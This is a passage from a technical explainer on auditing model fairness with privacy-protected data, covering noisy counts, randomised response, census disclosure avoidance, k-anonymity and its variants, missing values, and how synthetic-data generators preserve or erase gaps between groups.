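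| Insurance, 5,000 | Large | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Insurance, 1,000 | Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Insurance, 1,000 | Large | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The table leaves out the small-gap results for 5,000 records because the published figures are identical to those for 1,000 records. An appendix confirms the 1,000-record figures at ε = 0.05, so the 5,000-record figures are probably a copying error.

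Zaccour and colleagues conclude that noisy counts are reliable from about ε = 0.5 with 1,000 records, and from ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000. Shares of 0.26 or 0.41 are compatible with this because small samples often miss the baseline interval even without noise. Exact records for 1,550 people in the recidivism case gave a share of 0.59 for the small gap, and exact records for about 2,000 people in the insurance case gave 0.23. Noise therefore adds little to the error at ε = 1, but the shares of 0.28 and 0.06 at ε = 0.05 with 1,000 records do reflect noise. A value outside the interval can still lead to the same verdict, especially when the real gap is very large.

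Calculations for the Laplace mechanism support the two thresholds. In the recidivism case, adding noise to every cell count for 1,000 people gives the selection-rate gap a noise standard deviation of about 0.9 points at ε = 0.5 and 9 points at ε = 0.05. The sampling error is about 3 points and the true gap is −7 points, so roughly a fifth of releases at ε = 0.05 would show the wrong group as disadvantaged. With 7,750 people, the noise at ε = 0.05 falls to about 1.2 points, close to the sampling error at that sample size.

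Zaccour and colleagues write that misreadings are highly unlikely with 1,000 records and ε of 0.5 or more. However, their sample-size test showed that 1,000 exact records can already give the wrong sign. Adding noise at ε = 0.5 makes the audit hardly any worse, but the risk of a wrong sign remains.

### Randomised response

Under the Laplace mechanism, the data holder knows the true counts and adds noise to them once. Randomised response adds noise to each person's record, so whoever collects the records never sees the true values. Survey researchers have used it since the 1960s for embarrassing questions. The respondent tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each answer has a 75% chance of being true, so no single answer proves what the respondent's true answer is, and ε is ln 3,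 or about 1.1.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to audits. A company runs its model on its own records, randomises each column, including the true outcome and the model's decision, and sends the result to the auditor. A value in a column with k possible values stays the same with probability p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), and otherwise changes to one of the other values. The formula gives the probability of keeping a value, since p approaches 1 as ε grows, although the paper describes p as the probability that a value is "flipped".

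Suppose the true selection rates are 20% and 30%, and a quarter of the decisions are flipped at random. The first group's recorded rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%, and the second group's is 40%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. In general, flipping decisions multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a decision is left unflipped. If the company also randomises the protected attribute in the same way, some members of each group are recorded in the other. With groups of equal size, this shrinks the gap by the same factor again, to 2.5 points.

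The auditor can undo the randomisation by estimating the true rate as (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1), where λ is the recorded rate. This turns the recorded rates of 35% and 40% back into 20% and 30%. When both columns are randomised, the auditor applies the same algebra to the whole table of groups and decisions. An auditor who doesn't know p, or doesn't know that the company randomised the data, will understate every disparity, and collecting more records will not correct this.

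Even after the correction, randomised response is much less precise. For the group of 200 with 40 selected, the corrected rate at ε = 0.5 has a standard error of about 14 points, compared with 3.2 for the Laplace mechanism. With randomised response, the auditor would need about 4,000 people to match the precision of the Laplace mechanism with 200.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on Adult and on a larger set of US census survey records, with random forests that predict income. At ε = 10, audits using the randomised records estimated the gaps between the sexes about as well as or better than an audit with made-up queries. The errors grew at lower privacy budgets. They also tried differentially private synthetic records, which gave better estimates at ε = 10 but less stable ones at intermediate budgets on the census survey data.

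An auditor has to ask whether a privacy budget of 10 applies to each column or to the whole record. If it applies to each column, a yes/no value changes about once in 22,000 records, which is almost no protection. If it covers a whole Adult record of 14 columns, each column gets about 0.7, and a yes/no value changes about 33% of the time.

Their paper also covers the case where an auditor gets no data from the company and has to guess who its customers are. They trained an income model on Californians, for whom the selection-rate gap between the sexes was 0.01. When they queried the model with people from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by 0.13 on average. For comparison, the noise at ε = 0.05 in the worked example gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.20 for two groups of 200 and 0.02 for two groups of 2,000.

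### The US census before and after noise

The 2020 US census is the largest test of noisy counts. From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau mainly protected the published tables by swapping, which exchanges the details of similar households between places. For 2020 it adopted TopDown, a differentially private system that adds noise to the tables and then adjusts them so that no count is negative and the counts for small areas add up to those for larger ones. To let users judge the effects, the Bureau applied draft versions of the system to 2010 census data and released the results.

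Li, Coull and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, used these releases to compare a disparity before and after noise was added. They counted deaths before the age of 65 among Black and non-Hispanic white residents of each census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area, in Massachusetts and Georgia. They used the same deaths in every analysis and changed only the population counts. They estimated the ratio of Black to white death rates, adjusted for poverty in the tract.

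| Population counts | Massachusetts | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 census | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 2019 version, ε = 6 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 2020 version, ε = 6 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 2022 version, ε = 46.24 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

The differences are tiny next to the uncertainty in the estimates. The original ratio for Massachusetts has a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.29.

Results for single tracts were worse. Massachusetts has a small and concentrated Black population, and the two versions with ε = 6 tended to undercount it, which made Black death rates look too high. In 100 simulated datasets with known true values, this inflated the estimated effect of race by 3.9% with the 2019 version and 2.6% with the 2020 version, but by only 0.2% with the 2022 version. The 2022 version did better mainly because it had a much larger privacy budget (ε = 46), which makes its formal privacy guarantee extremely weak.

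County figures can change far more. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* gives two examples of death rates computed with the old and the new population counts. In McCulloch County, Texas, the rate for Black residents was 24% lower with the old counts, and in Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21% higher. The rates for white residents barely moved in either county, so the noise made one disparity look larger and shifted the other in the opposite direction. These are striking cases, and they don't show how often such errors happen.

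Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found that the noisy counts were too inaccurate to use without adjustment, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjusted counts were about as accurate as those from swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, except in places with few residents.

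The "before" figures in all these comparisons are not exact either. Li and colleagues' baseline had already been through swapping, and the census tends to undercount people who are not white. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) found that swapping makes places look more racially mixed than they are, and that it appears to bias some racial statistics in the opposite direction from differential privacy. So a difference between the old and new tables may come from errors in both.

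A June 2026 order, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), has since banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product, with the stated aim of accuracy. The agencies must instead make the data less detailed, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data but does not affect products the bureau has already published, such as the 2020 census.

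The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), objects that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped people from reconstructing individual records. APDU, a data users' association, adds in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) that the order has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, from which Zaccour and colleagues took their health insurance records.

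An auditor who knows the distribution of the added noise can widen the confidence interval to allow for it. If the data holder instead withholds every count below 5, the table omits the lender's 3 wrongly approved people in group A, and the auditor cannot calculate that group's false-positive rate from it.

### Questions fixed in advance

An auditor working from counts can only answer questions that somebody chose before making the tables. With only a table of scores by race, ProPublica could not have adjusted its COMPAS results for age and prior offences. If the tables use one cut-off for a risk score, the auditor cannot find out whether the gap is larger at another. If the data holder has merged two ethnic groups, as in the New York insurance data, the auditor cannot separate them. Answering a follow-up question requires a new table, which uses more of the privacy budget.

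Zaccour and colleagues recommend routinely publishing noisy confusion matrices and using them for first checks, with access to individual records for full audits. They also want independent researchers to have a say in which statistics and groups the tables cover. A partial solution is to let auditors send their own queries and receive noisy answers, as LinkedIn and Dailymotion did in an audit of their recommendation systems, but this only works if the company cooperates.

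## Auditing from anonymised or trimmed records

Individual records let an auditor study questions that ready-made tables don't cover, but data holders usually remove some detail before sharing them. They make values less precise, delete rows or columns, or leave cells blank. How much this harms the audit depends mainly on whether each row still includes the decision the model made from the full record. If it does, a less precise age cannot change anyone's decision, and the selection-rate gap changes only when rows are missing or the protected attribute has been altered. If the auditor has to run the model on the altered records, any lost detail can change a decision.

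### k-anonymity on ten loan applicants

Suppose a lender wants to share ten decisions, and an outsider might know an applicant's sex, age and district. Privacy researchers call such traits quasi-identifiers. The lender can make their values less precise (generalisation) or delete a value or a whole row (suppression). Rows that then have the same quasi-identifier values form an equivalence class, and k-anonymity requires at least k rows in every class.

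| Row | Sex | Age | District | Decision | Age band | Rows in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 24 | North | Approved | 20–29 | 2 |
| 2 | Woman | 27 | North | Refused | 20–29 | 2 |
| 3 | Woman | 43 | South | Refused | 40–49 | 1 (deleted) |
| 4 | Woman | 58 | North | Refused | 50–59 | 1 (deleted) |
| 5 | Man | 31 | North | Approved | 30–39 | 3 |
| 6 | Man | 34 | North | Approved | 30–39 | 3 |
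| 7 | Man | 38 | North | Approved | 30–39 | 3 |
| 8 | Man | 42 | South | Refused | 40–49 | 3 |
| 9 | Man | 45 | South | Refused | 40–49 | 3 |
| 10 | Man | 49 | South | Refused | 40–49 | 3 |

The lender chooses k = 2 and puts ages into ten-year bands. Rows 3 and 4 are still unique, so the lender deletes them. In the original data, the model approved 1 of 4 women and 3 of 6 men, a gap of −25 percentage points. In the released file, the figures are 1 of 2 and 3 of 6, so the gap is zero and the auditor misses the disparity. The deletions removed half the women and none of the men, because in a small group fewer people share an age band and district with someone else.

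The same deletions could also have widened the gap. If the model had approved the 43-year-old woman and refused the 24-year-old, the released file would show 0 of 2 women approved and a gap of −50 points.

The lender could instead have released rows 3 and 4 as "40 to 59, any district", which would have kept both women and the 25-point gap. It could also have hidden the sex in rows 3, 8, 9 and 10 to make one class of four, but then the auditor could not have counted those four people in either group.

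An auditor can work out how much the deletions might matter if the data holder discloses how many rows it deleted from each group. If it deleted a share s of a group, and the remaining rows have a selection rate r, the group's true rate lies between (1 − s)r and (1 − s)r + s. For the women in the example, that is between 25% and 75%, so the real gap could be anywhere from −25 to +25 points. A limit on deletions across the whole file gives much less assurance. If a third of the people are women, a 20% limit would let the data holder delete 60% of them.

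*Diversifying Anonymized Data with Diversity Constraints* (2020) warns that anonymised data can exclude minority groups, and proposes an algorithm, DIVA, to prevent this. DIVA makes records k-anonymous while meeting preset conditions on who must appear in them and suppressing as few values as it can. For an audit, the conditions would also have to cover the decisions, since a file with the right number of women can still misstate the share of women who were approved.

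### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

The lender refused all three men in rows 8 to 10, so anyone who knows that a man in his forties from the South district is in the file learns that he was refused, although the file is 2-anonymous. ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 2 requires at least two different decisions in each class. The lender can meet this requirement by merging the men into one class, "30 to 49, any district", with three approvals and three refusals. The men's selection rate stays at 50%, but the auditor can no longer see that the model approved every man in his thirties and refused every man in his forties.

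*(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (2025) works out how much this protection can weaken when someone links several anonymised datasets. This gives a data holder a reason to refuse an auditor who asks for a second extract with finer age bands.

t-closeness limits how far each class may differ from the whole file, so that an intruder who finds a person's class learns little about the sensitive column, as *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) explains. For a yes/no decision, the usual distance is simply the difference between the approval rates in the class and in the file.

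Suppose the lender keeps all ten rows, with the four women in one class and the six men in another. The approval rate is 40% overall, 25% for the women and 50% for the men, so the distances from the overall rate are 0.15 and 0.10. At t = 0.1 the women's class fails. To pass, the lender would have to delete refused women or mix the sexes in one class, and either step removes evidence of the gap in approval rates.

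When the decision is the sensitive column and each equivalence class contains only one sex, t-closeness limits the gap in selection rates that an auditor can find. Each sex's selection rate is an average of class rates that all lie within t of the overall rate, so the gap in the released file cannot exceed 2t. With t = 0.05, an auditor cannot find a gap above 10 percentage points, however large the real one is. Arcolezi and colleagues mention earlier research on choosing t to balance privacy against fairness in a dataset. That may help a developer who wants less biased training data, but in an audit the same setting hides the disparity.

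### Audits of recorded decisions

A doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), uses an example of seven credit decisions to show how much the measured gap in selection rates depends on which row is deleted. The lender approved three of four men and one of three women, a gap of about 42 percentage points. Deleting a rejected woman narrows the gap to 25 points, while deleting the approved woman widens it to 75.

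| Deleted row | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | −42 points |
| An approved man | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −33 points |
| A refused man | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −67 points |
| A refused woman | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | −25 points |
| An approved woman | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | −75 points |

The thesis also tests larger datasets, though it anonymises published patterns rather than records. A pattern is a combination of traits and an outcome, with a count of how often it occurs. It is discriminatory if a protected group fares worse than others by more than a set factor. On a German credit dataset, making the patterns k-anonymous removed up to 94% of the discriminatory ones and created none. On the Adult dataset, it removed none and, in some settings, created new ones. The same method can therefore err in different directions on different datasets.

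No published study appears to have audited one fixed model on both real records and a k-anonymised copy and compared the fairness gaps. The nearest evidence comes from Airbnb and concerns decisions by human hosts. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company compares the rates at which hosts accept guests perceived as Black and guests perceived as white.

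Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in 2021 guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, against 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.4. With gaps this small, an anonymised audit has to detect changes of about one point to be useful.

Airbnb's system counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests and groups guests with similar counts into classes of at least k. It then replaces some of the counts with the class average. An outside partner uses first names and profile photos to record each guest's likely perceived race, and the company cannot link the answer back to an account. If everyone in a class has the same perceived race, the system changes one guest's recorded race at random so that the class has two different values.

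Averaging within a class can shrink a gap between groups. In one of the worked examples, a guest with one acceptance and one rejection shares a class with a guest who has one acceptance and two rejections. Averaging gives each guest 1 acceptance and 1.5 rejections, so acceptance rates of 50% and 33% both become 40%. If one guest is Black and the other white, the averaging has removed the difference between them.

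Basu and colleagues simulated experiments in which a website change narrows the gap by a known amount. The table shows the results for a true reduction of one point and 400,000 booking requests, from about 1,100 simulations at each setting.

| k | Average estimated change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anonymisation) | 0.99 points | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.97 points | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 points | 0.52 |
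| 50 | 0.93 points | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.89 points | 0.64 |

The estimates shrank by 3.4% at k = 5 and 11.3% at k = 100, both small compared with the random variation. Anonymisation also raised the smallest change that an experiment could reliably detect, by up to 0.25 points at k = 5 or 10 and by 0.25 to 0.5 points at k = 100. The team judged k = 5 good enough and recommended longer experiments to make up for the lost sensitivity.

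These results are much better than the ten-row example would suggest, partly because of the design. Race is not a quasi-identifier in Airbnb's system, so a Black guest's row does not become unique just because there are fewer Black guests. The simulation also assigned guests to groups at random, so the groups differed only in how often hosts accepted them. Basu and colleagues note that anonymisation is more likely to alter the records of very active guests. If one real group had more such guests, its records would lose more detail, and the simulation could not detect that.

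*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that applies randomised response to members' self-reported race and then computes the gaps on encrypted data. The system does not use k-anonymity.

### Models retrained on anonymised records

Arcolezi and colleagues ran a much broader test of a different question. They used Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, a newer income dataset from the American Community Survey. They set k at values up to 100, ℓ at 2 and t between 0.45 and 0.55, and repeated every experiment 40 times. To simulate the worst case for privacy, they treated every column except the outcome as a quasi-identifier, including sex and race. They let the software delete up to 20% of the rows, because it could not reach the high values of k with lower limits. They then trained models on the anonymised records and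 tested them on other records generalised in the same way.

On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the gaps grew sharply.

| Metric | Original records | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive-rate gap | 0.2 | nearly 0.8 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.38 | about 0.68 |

The figures in the paper's text show one gap rising roughly four-fold and the other less than doubling, although the abstract puts the damage at up to "four orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000). With race as the protected attribute, the gaps on Adult rose only slightly, and only for some values of k. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group metrics got worse for both gender and race; the third is the gap in accuracy.

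Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the rise to generalisation and suppression, which distort the relationship between group, traits and outcome. One probable mechanism is that occupation, age and working hours lose most of their detail, while sex, which has only two values, stays informative unless the software alters it. A new model would then rely more on sex for its predictions.

The t-closeness results at k = 100 closely match those for k-anonymity, as expected given that the study splits incomes at the median. About half of the people are above the median, so the share above it in any class can't differ from the share in the whole dataset by much more than 0.5. A t-closeness limit of 0.5 or 0.55 therefore excludes almost nothing.

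Most scores for individual fairness, which measure whether a model treats similar people alike, improved over the same range. The average difference between predictions for similar people fell to almost zero once k reached 10. This happens because generalisation gives many people identical records, and a model makes the same prediction for identical records. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that the model is not really treating people better and that a company could use this effect to make a model look fair.

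Varying the share of rows the software could delete from 10% to 50% had mixed effects on the group gaps. Dataset size and model type made little difference. The gaps were widest when the income cut-off was near the median.

Arcolezi and colleagues trained and tested new models on anonymised data. Their results mean that a company that trains on anonymised records should expect wider gaps between groups. They also matter to an auditor who has to train a copy of the audited model on anonymised records, because the copy could have a wide gap that the original lacks. The models were new, so the study does not show how much anonymised data would mislead an auditor about a model already in use.

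### Missing columns

Zaccour and colleagues point out that dropping columns does not harm the metrics if the rows include the model's recorded decisions. They tested the case where the auditor has to run the model on records with columns missing. They ranked the 18 features by their influence on the predictions and removed them one by one, starting with the least influential. The table shows the share of estimates inside the baseline interval for the model's real (small) and artificial (large) racial gaps, using the same metrics as their noisy-count results.

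| Case | Gap | 1 column missing | 6 missing | 12 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | Small | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Recidivism | Large | 0.12 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Insurance | Small | 0.61 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| Insurance | Large | 0.51 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that the recidivism audit becomes unreliable after losing five to seven weak features, and the insurance audit after losing two or three. The recidivism model depends on a few strong predictors, whereas the insurance model draws on more of them. But the five-to-seven figure holds only for the small gap. When the recidivism gap was large, removing just the weakest feature left only 12% of the estimates inside the interval. An auditor does not know the size of the gap beforehand, so there is no safe number of features to drop.

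When the gap was large, missing columns pushed the estimates towards zero, so the audit understated the disparity or missed it. This is partly because the artificial gap ties the group labels to the model's original decisions, so almost any change in those decisions weakens the link. If missing columns flip 10% of positive decisions and 10% of negative ones, the measured gap falls by about a fifth.

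Removing columns from the records can make an audit understate or overstate the gap between groups. If the lender's model penalises people for short credit histories, and group A has shorter ones, an audit without that column will understate the gap. If the model also favours people who have lived longer at the same address, as group A has, an audit without the address column will overstate it.

### Values missing in one group

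Values are often missing more frequently for some groups than for others. Zaccour and colleagues cite an audit of a candidate-screening system that found significant differences of this kind. To test the effect, they removed values at random from the model's five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. With 1% of the values missing, an average of 72% of the estimates stayed inside the baseline interval when the auditor could run the original model, compared with 25% when the auditor had to train a copy.

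Each average covers 12 results (two datasets, two gap sizes and three metrics), and the results vary widely. The table splits them by gap size.

| Model the auditor tests | Gap | 1% of values missing | 5% missing | 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Small | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Original | Large | 0.68 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Copy | Small | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Copy | Large | 0 | 0 | 0 |

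Estimates for the original model get steadily worse as more values are missing, but estimates for the copy are almost equally poor from 1% to 20% missing. Missing values are therefore probably not the main cause of the copy's low average. With complete records, about 69% of the copy's estimates fell inside the interval, even when the gap was large. Some other difference between the two experiments may explain the drop to zero, and the 25% should not be read as the effect of 1% missing data.

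When the original model treated the groups almost equally, blanks in one group's records made the audit overstate the disparity, which can lead to a false alarm. When the real gap was large, the blanks made the audit understate it slightly. This is probably because a tree-based model sends blank values down a default branch at each split, which shifts decisions only for the group that has blanks. If the two groups start with similar rates, the shift creates a gap, but if the model already marks nearly everyone in the affected group positive, the shift can only lower that group's rate and narrow the gap.

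Zaccour and colleagues studied each kind of damage separately and expect a dataset with several kinds to be unusable for an audit. An auditor can count the blanks in each group before starting, but cannot notice a missing column without the full list of the model's inputs.

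## How synthetic records keep or lose a difference between groups

The faults in a synthetic file lie in the relationships between columns. Counting blanks won't reveal them, because every row is complete. The file keeps a gap between groups only if its generator captures the relationship between the protected attribute and the column where the gap appears. Different types of generator capture different relationships, so an auditor who knows which type was used can often predict which gaps will be wrong.

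### From real records to invented ones

Most differentially private generators work in the three steps that McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) set out in *Winning the NIST Contest*, which describes their winning entry to the 2018 competition.

1. The method selects a few small tables of counts, such as sex by employment status.
2. It counts the real records in each cell of those tables and adds random noise.
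3. It fits a model that agrees with the noisy tables as closely as possible, and draws synthetic people from it.

Many datasets would agree with the same few tables. Private-PGM, the fitting program that McKenna and colleagues use, picks the solution with the highest entropy, so it adds no relationship beyond those the tables imply. If no table contains both sex and income, the synthetic records show only the link between sex and income that follows from the other tables.

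Generators without a privacy guarantee don't add privacy noise, but they still have to simplify the data. Fifteen columns with ten values each allow 10¹⁵ different records, far more than any dataset could contain.

### What each generator can represent

MST, the general-purpose version of the winning entry, links all the attributes in a tree of pairs. To choose the pairs, it compares each pair's real table with the table expected if the two attributes were unrelated, which it estimates from noisy counts of the single attributes. It adds pairs one at a time, favouring those whose tables differ most and skipping any that would close a loop. This selection uses a third of the privacy budget, and the noisy counts use the rest.

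A tree has only one path between any two attributes. In Adult, the family-relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so the tree will probably link sex to that column and may capture the income gap between the sexes only through it. A tree can also miss rules that involve several attributes. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) found in a test on US population data that MST's tables failed to capture some constraints on children's records, even with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 10).

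MST lets users list pairs of columns that it must include. In the competition, a third of the score depended on income inequality and the gender wage gap in each city. Doing well on that part required only one accurate table, of sex, city and income, so McKenna and colleagues made MST include it. At ε = 1, their error score for that part was 0.04, against 0.22 and 0.28 for two of the other top five entries.

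PrivBayes, another entry in the same competition, uses a Bayesian network, which puts the attributes in order and gives each one a few "parents" among those before it. *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with age, schooling and income. The generator draws an age, then schooling based on age, then income based on schooling. Two synthetic people with the same schooling therefore have the same chance of a high income, whatever their ages. An attribute can have several parents, so PrivBayes can capture relationships that a tree can't, but a cap on table size limits the number of parents. A smaller privacy budget lowers the cap and makes the network simpler.

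*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) chooses which tables to measure based on a workload, a list of questions supplied by the user. It starts with noisy counts of single attributes and then works in rounds. In each round, it looks for a table that the current model estimates poorly, taking into account the table's relevance to the workload and the noise that measuring it would add. It measures that table, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out. If the workload includes tables of three attributes, AIM can measure them directly. Across six datasets, its average error on all three-attribute tables was 8.4 times lower than MST's. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for making synthetic data about cars, uses AIM because it performed best in a recent benchmark.

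AIM can also put an upper bound on the error in each table in the workload without weakening the privacy guarantee. In one test the bounds always held, but they were typically 4.4 times the actual error for measured tables and 8.3 times for the others. An auditor can ask for these bounds and the list of measured tables, both of which the privacy guarantee already covers.

*Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (Faul, Spycher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Gaussian copula generates synthetic data without tables. The software estimates each column's distribution separately and converts every value to its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. It then fits a bell-shaped joint distribution to the ranks, with one correlation for each pair of columns. To make a synthetic person, it draws a set of correlated ranks and converts them back into ages, incomes and so on. Faul and colleagues add no noise,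 arguing that such simple models are less likely to reproduce individual patients. This gives no formal privacy guarantee, but *Differentially Private Release of High-Dimensional Datasets using the Gaussian Copula* (Asghar, Ding and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that does.

A copula links every pair of columns directly, so it avoids the problem of gaps that pass through a third column. But one correlation can only describe a steady rise or fall. Suppose half of group A works very short hours and half very long hours, while everyone in group B works about 40. The correlation between group and hours is near zero, so the synthetic groups work similar hours, and a model that selects people with long hours shows no gap. Similarly, with three or more groups, if the software stores ethnicity as one column ordered A, B, C, the synthetic selection rate for B will fall between those for A and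 C, even if B's real rate is the lowest. Faul and colleagues use a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, which can represent more complicated patterns.

CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to tell them from real ones. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, designed it for tables that mix categories and numbers and have rare categories. During training, the method picks a category, such as "self-employed", and the first network has to produce rows that belong to it. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) credits this conditioning with keeping relationships between columns consistent, such as those between employment type, income and loan default. CTGAN can in principle learn any relationship, but nobody can tell from the trained network which ones it has learned. It also has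 no formal privacy guarantee, and McKenna and colleagues report in the AIM paper that differentially private versions of CTGAN do worse than PrivBayes.

| Generator | What it stores | When a gap between two groups survives |
|---|---|---|
| MST | Tables for pairs of attributes that form a tree | The tree includes the pair, or the path between the two attributes happens to carry the whole gap |
| PrivBayes | A table for each attribute and its parents | One table includes both attributes, or the network happens to carry the whole gap |
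| AIM | Tables chosen in rounds to suit a workload | As for PrivBayes, and the auditor can put the pair in the workload |
| Gaussian copula | One correlation per pair | The outcome has two values and the gap doesn't depend on other attributes |
| CTGAN | Neural network weights | Only a comparison with real data can show |

### When a gap passes through a third attribute

Suppose a generator has a table of group by full-time work and another of full-time work by high income, but none with both group and income. Let Z = 1 mean that a person works full-time and Y = 1 that they have a high income. In the synthetic data, people with the same working pattern have the same chance of a high income, whichever group they belong to. The share of group g with a high income is therefore

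P(Y=1 ∣ Z=0) + P(Z=1 ∣ g) × [P(Y=1 ∣ Z=1) − P(Y=1 ∣ Z=0)].

Subtracting group A's share from group B's cancels the first term and leaves a product of two gaps:

synthetic gap = [P(Z=1 ∣ B) − P(Z=1 ∣ A)] × [P(Y=1 ∣ Z=1) − P(Y=1 ∣ Z=0)].

The table below applies this to 1,000 people in each group, with no noise.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers | 300 | 700 |
| – with a high income, real records | 130 | 370 |
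| – with a high income, synthetic records | 150 | 350 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 300 |
| – with a high income, real records | 120 | 80 |
| – with a high income, synthetic records | 140 | 60 |
| All with a high income, real records | 250 (25%) | 450 (45%) |
| All with a high income, synthetic records | 290 (29%) | 410 (41%) |

The share of people working full time is 0.4 higher in group B, and the share with high incomes is 0.3 higher among full-time workers. The gap in high incomes between the groups is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the synthetic records, compared with 0.20 in the real records. An auditor who counts any gap above 0.15 as a disparity would find one in the real records but not in the synthetic records.

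The missing 0.08 comes from income differences between groups A and B among people with the same working pattern. Among full-time workers, 43% of group A and 53% of group B have high incomes, and the generator replaces both figures with the pooled 50%. Both tables it stored are exactly right, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same two tables can also produce the other two kinds of error, because the synthetic gap stays at 0.12 whatever the real gap is. If the real gap were zero, the auditor would raise a false alarm. The auditor could also get the direction of the gap wrong. If members of group A were 25 points more likely to have a high income than members of group B with the same working pattern, group A would be 9 points ahead overall, but the synthetic records would still put group B 12 points ahead.

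Longer paths weaken the gap further. Adding a second yes/no attribute to the path, with another gap of 0.3, reduces the product to 0.036. This could help explain why most of the gaps in Yuan and Wang's Adult audits disappeared.

McKenna and colleagues give an example of this kind of false alarm. They took 1,000 records from the 1940 US census and measured two tables, sex by labour-force status and labour-force status by school attendance, with heavy noise (a standard deviation of 50 people per count). In the real records, 21% of the men and 22% of the women attended school, compared with 24% and 45% in the fitted model. The noise explains only part of this gap, since the exact tables would still have given 17% and 27%. Among people outside the labour force, 45% of the men and 11% of the women attended school, but the model gives both sexes the pooled rate. This raises the women's total because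 far more women than men were outside the labour force.

McKenna and colleagues consider the estimate reasonable for a table they never measured. An auditor who needed the gap in school attendance between the sexes would have had to ask for the table of sex by school attendance in advance.

### Decisions depend on combinations of traits

Even when synthetic data is forced to match the real counts of each outcome in each group, an audit that runs the model on the synthetic people can give the wrong result, because the model's decisions depend on combinations of other traits. For example, a model might select people who have both a degree and full-time work.

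| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and full-time work | 50 | 25 |
| Degree only | 0 | 25 |
| Full-time work only | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 |

The model selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Half of each group has a degree and half works full-time, so neither trait is related to group on its own. A generator that stores all three pair tables exactly (group by degree, group by work, degree by work) will give both groups the same 37.5% selection rate. A Gaussian copula also removes the gap, because it uses one correlation between degree and work for everybody. Only a table of all three attributes shows that degrees and full-time work are correlated in group A but not in group B.

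Real models use many more traits, and no generator can store a table of all of them. One partial remedy is to fit a separate generator to each group and combine the results. In the example, a tree fitted to group A alone would include the link between degree and work and reproduce the 50% correctly. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* tested this on US census survey records for Black and white men and women. The paper measured the average distance between real and synthetic two-attribute tables on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

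| MST, distance for each group | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no noise | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| One generator, ε = 10 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Separate generators, ε = 10 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| One generator, ε = 1 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Separate generators, ε = 1 | 5.6 | 16.4 |

With a single generator, removing all the noise barely changed the error, so the error comes from the tree and a larger privacy budget would not fix it. Separate generators halved the distance for Black men at ε = 10 but did not help at ε = 1, where the noise outweighs the gain because the group is small. The study did not run a fixed model on the synthetic records, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the selection-rate gap.

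### Attaching the decisions before making the data

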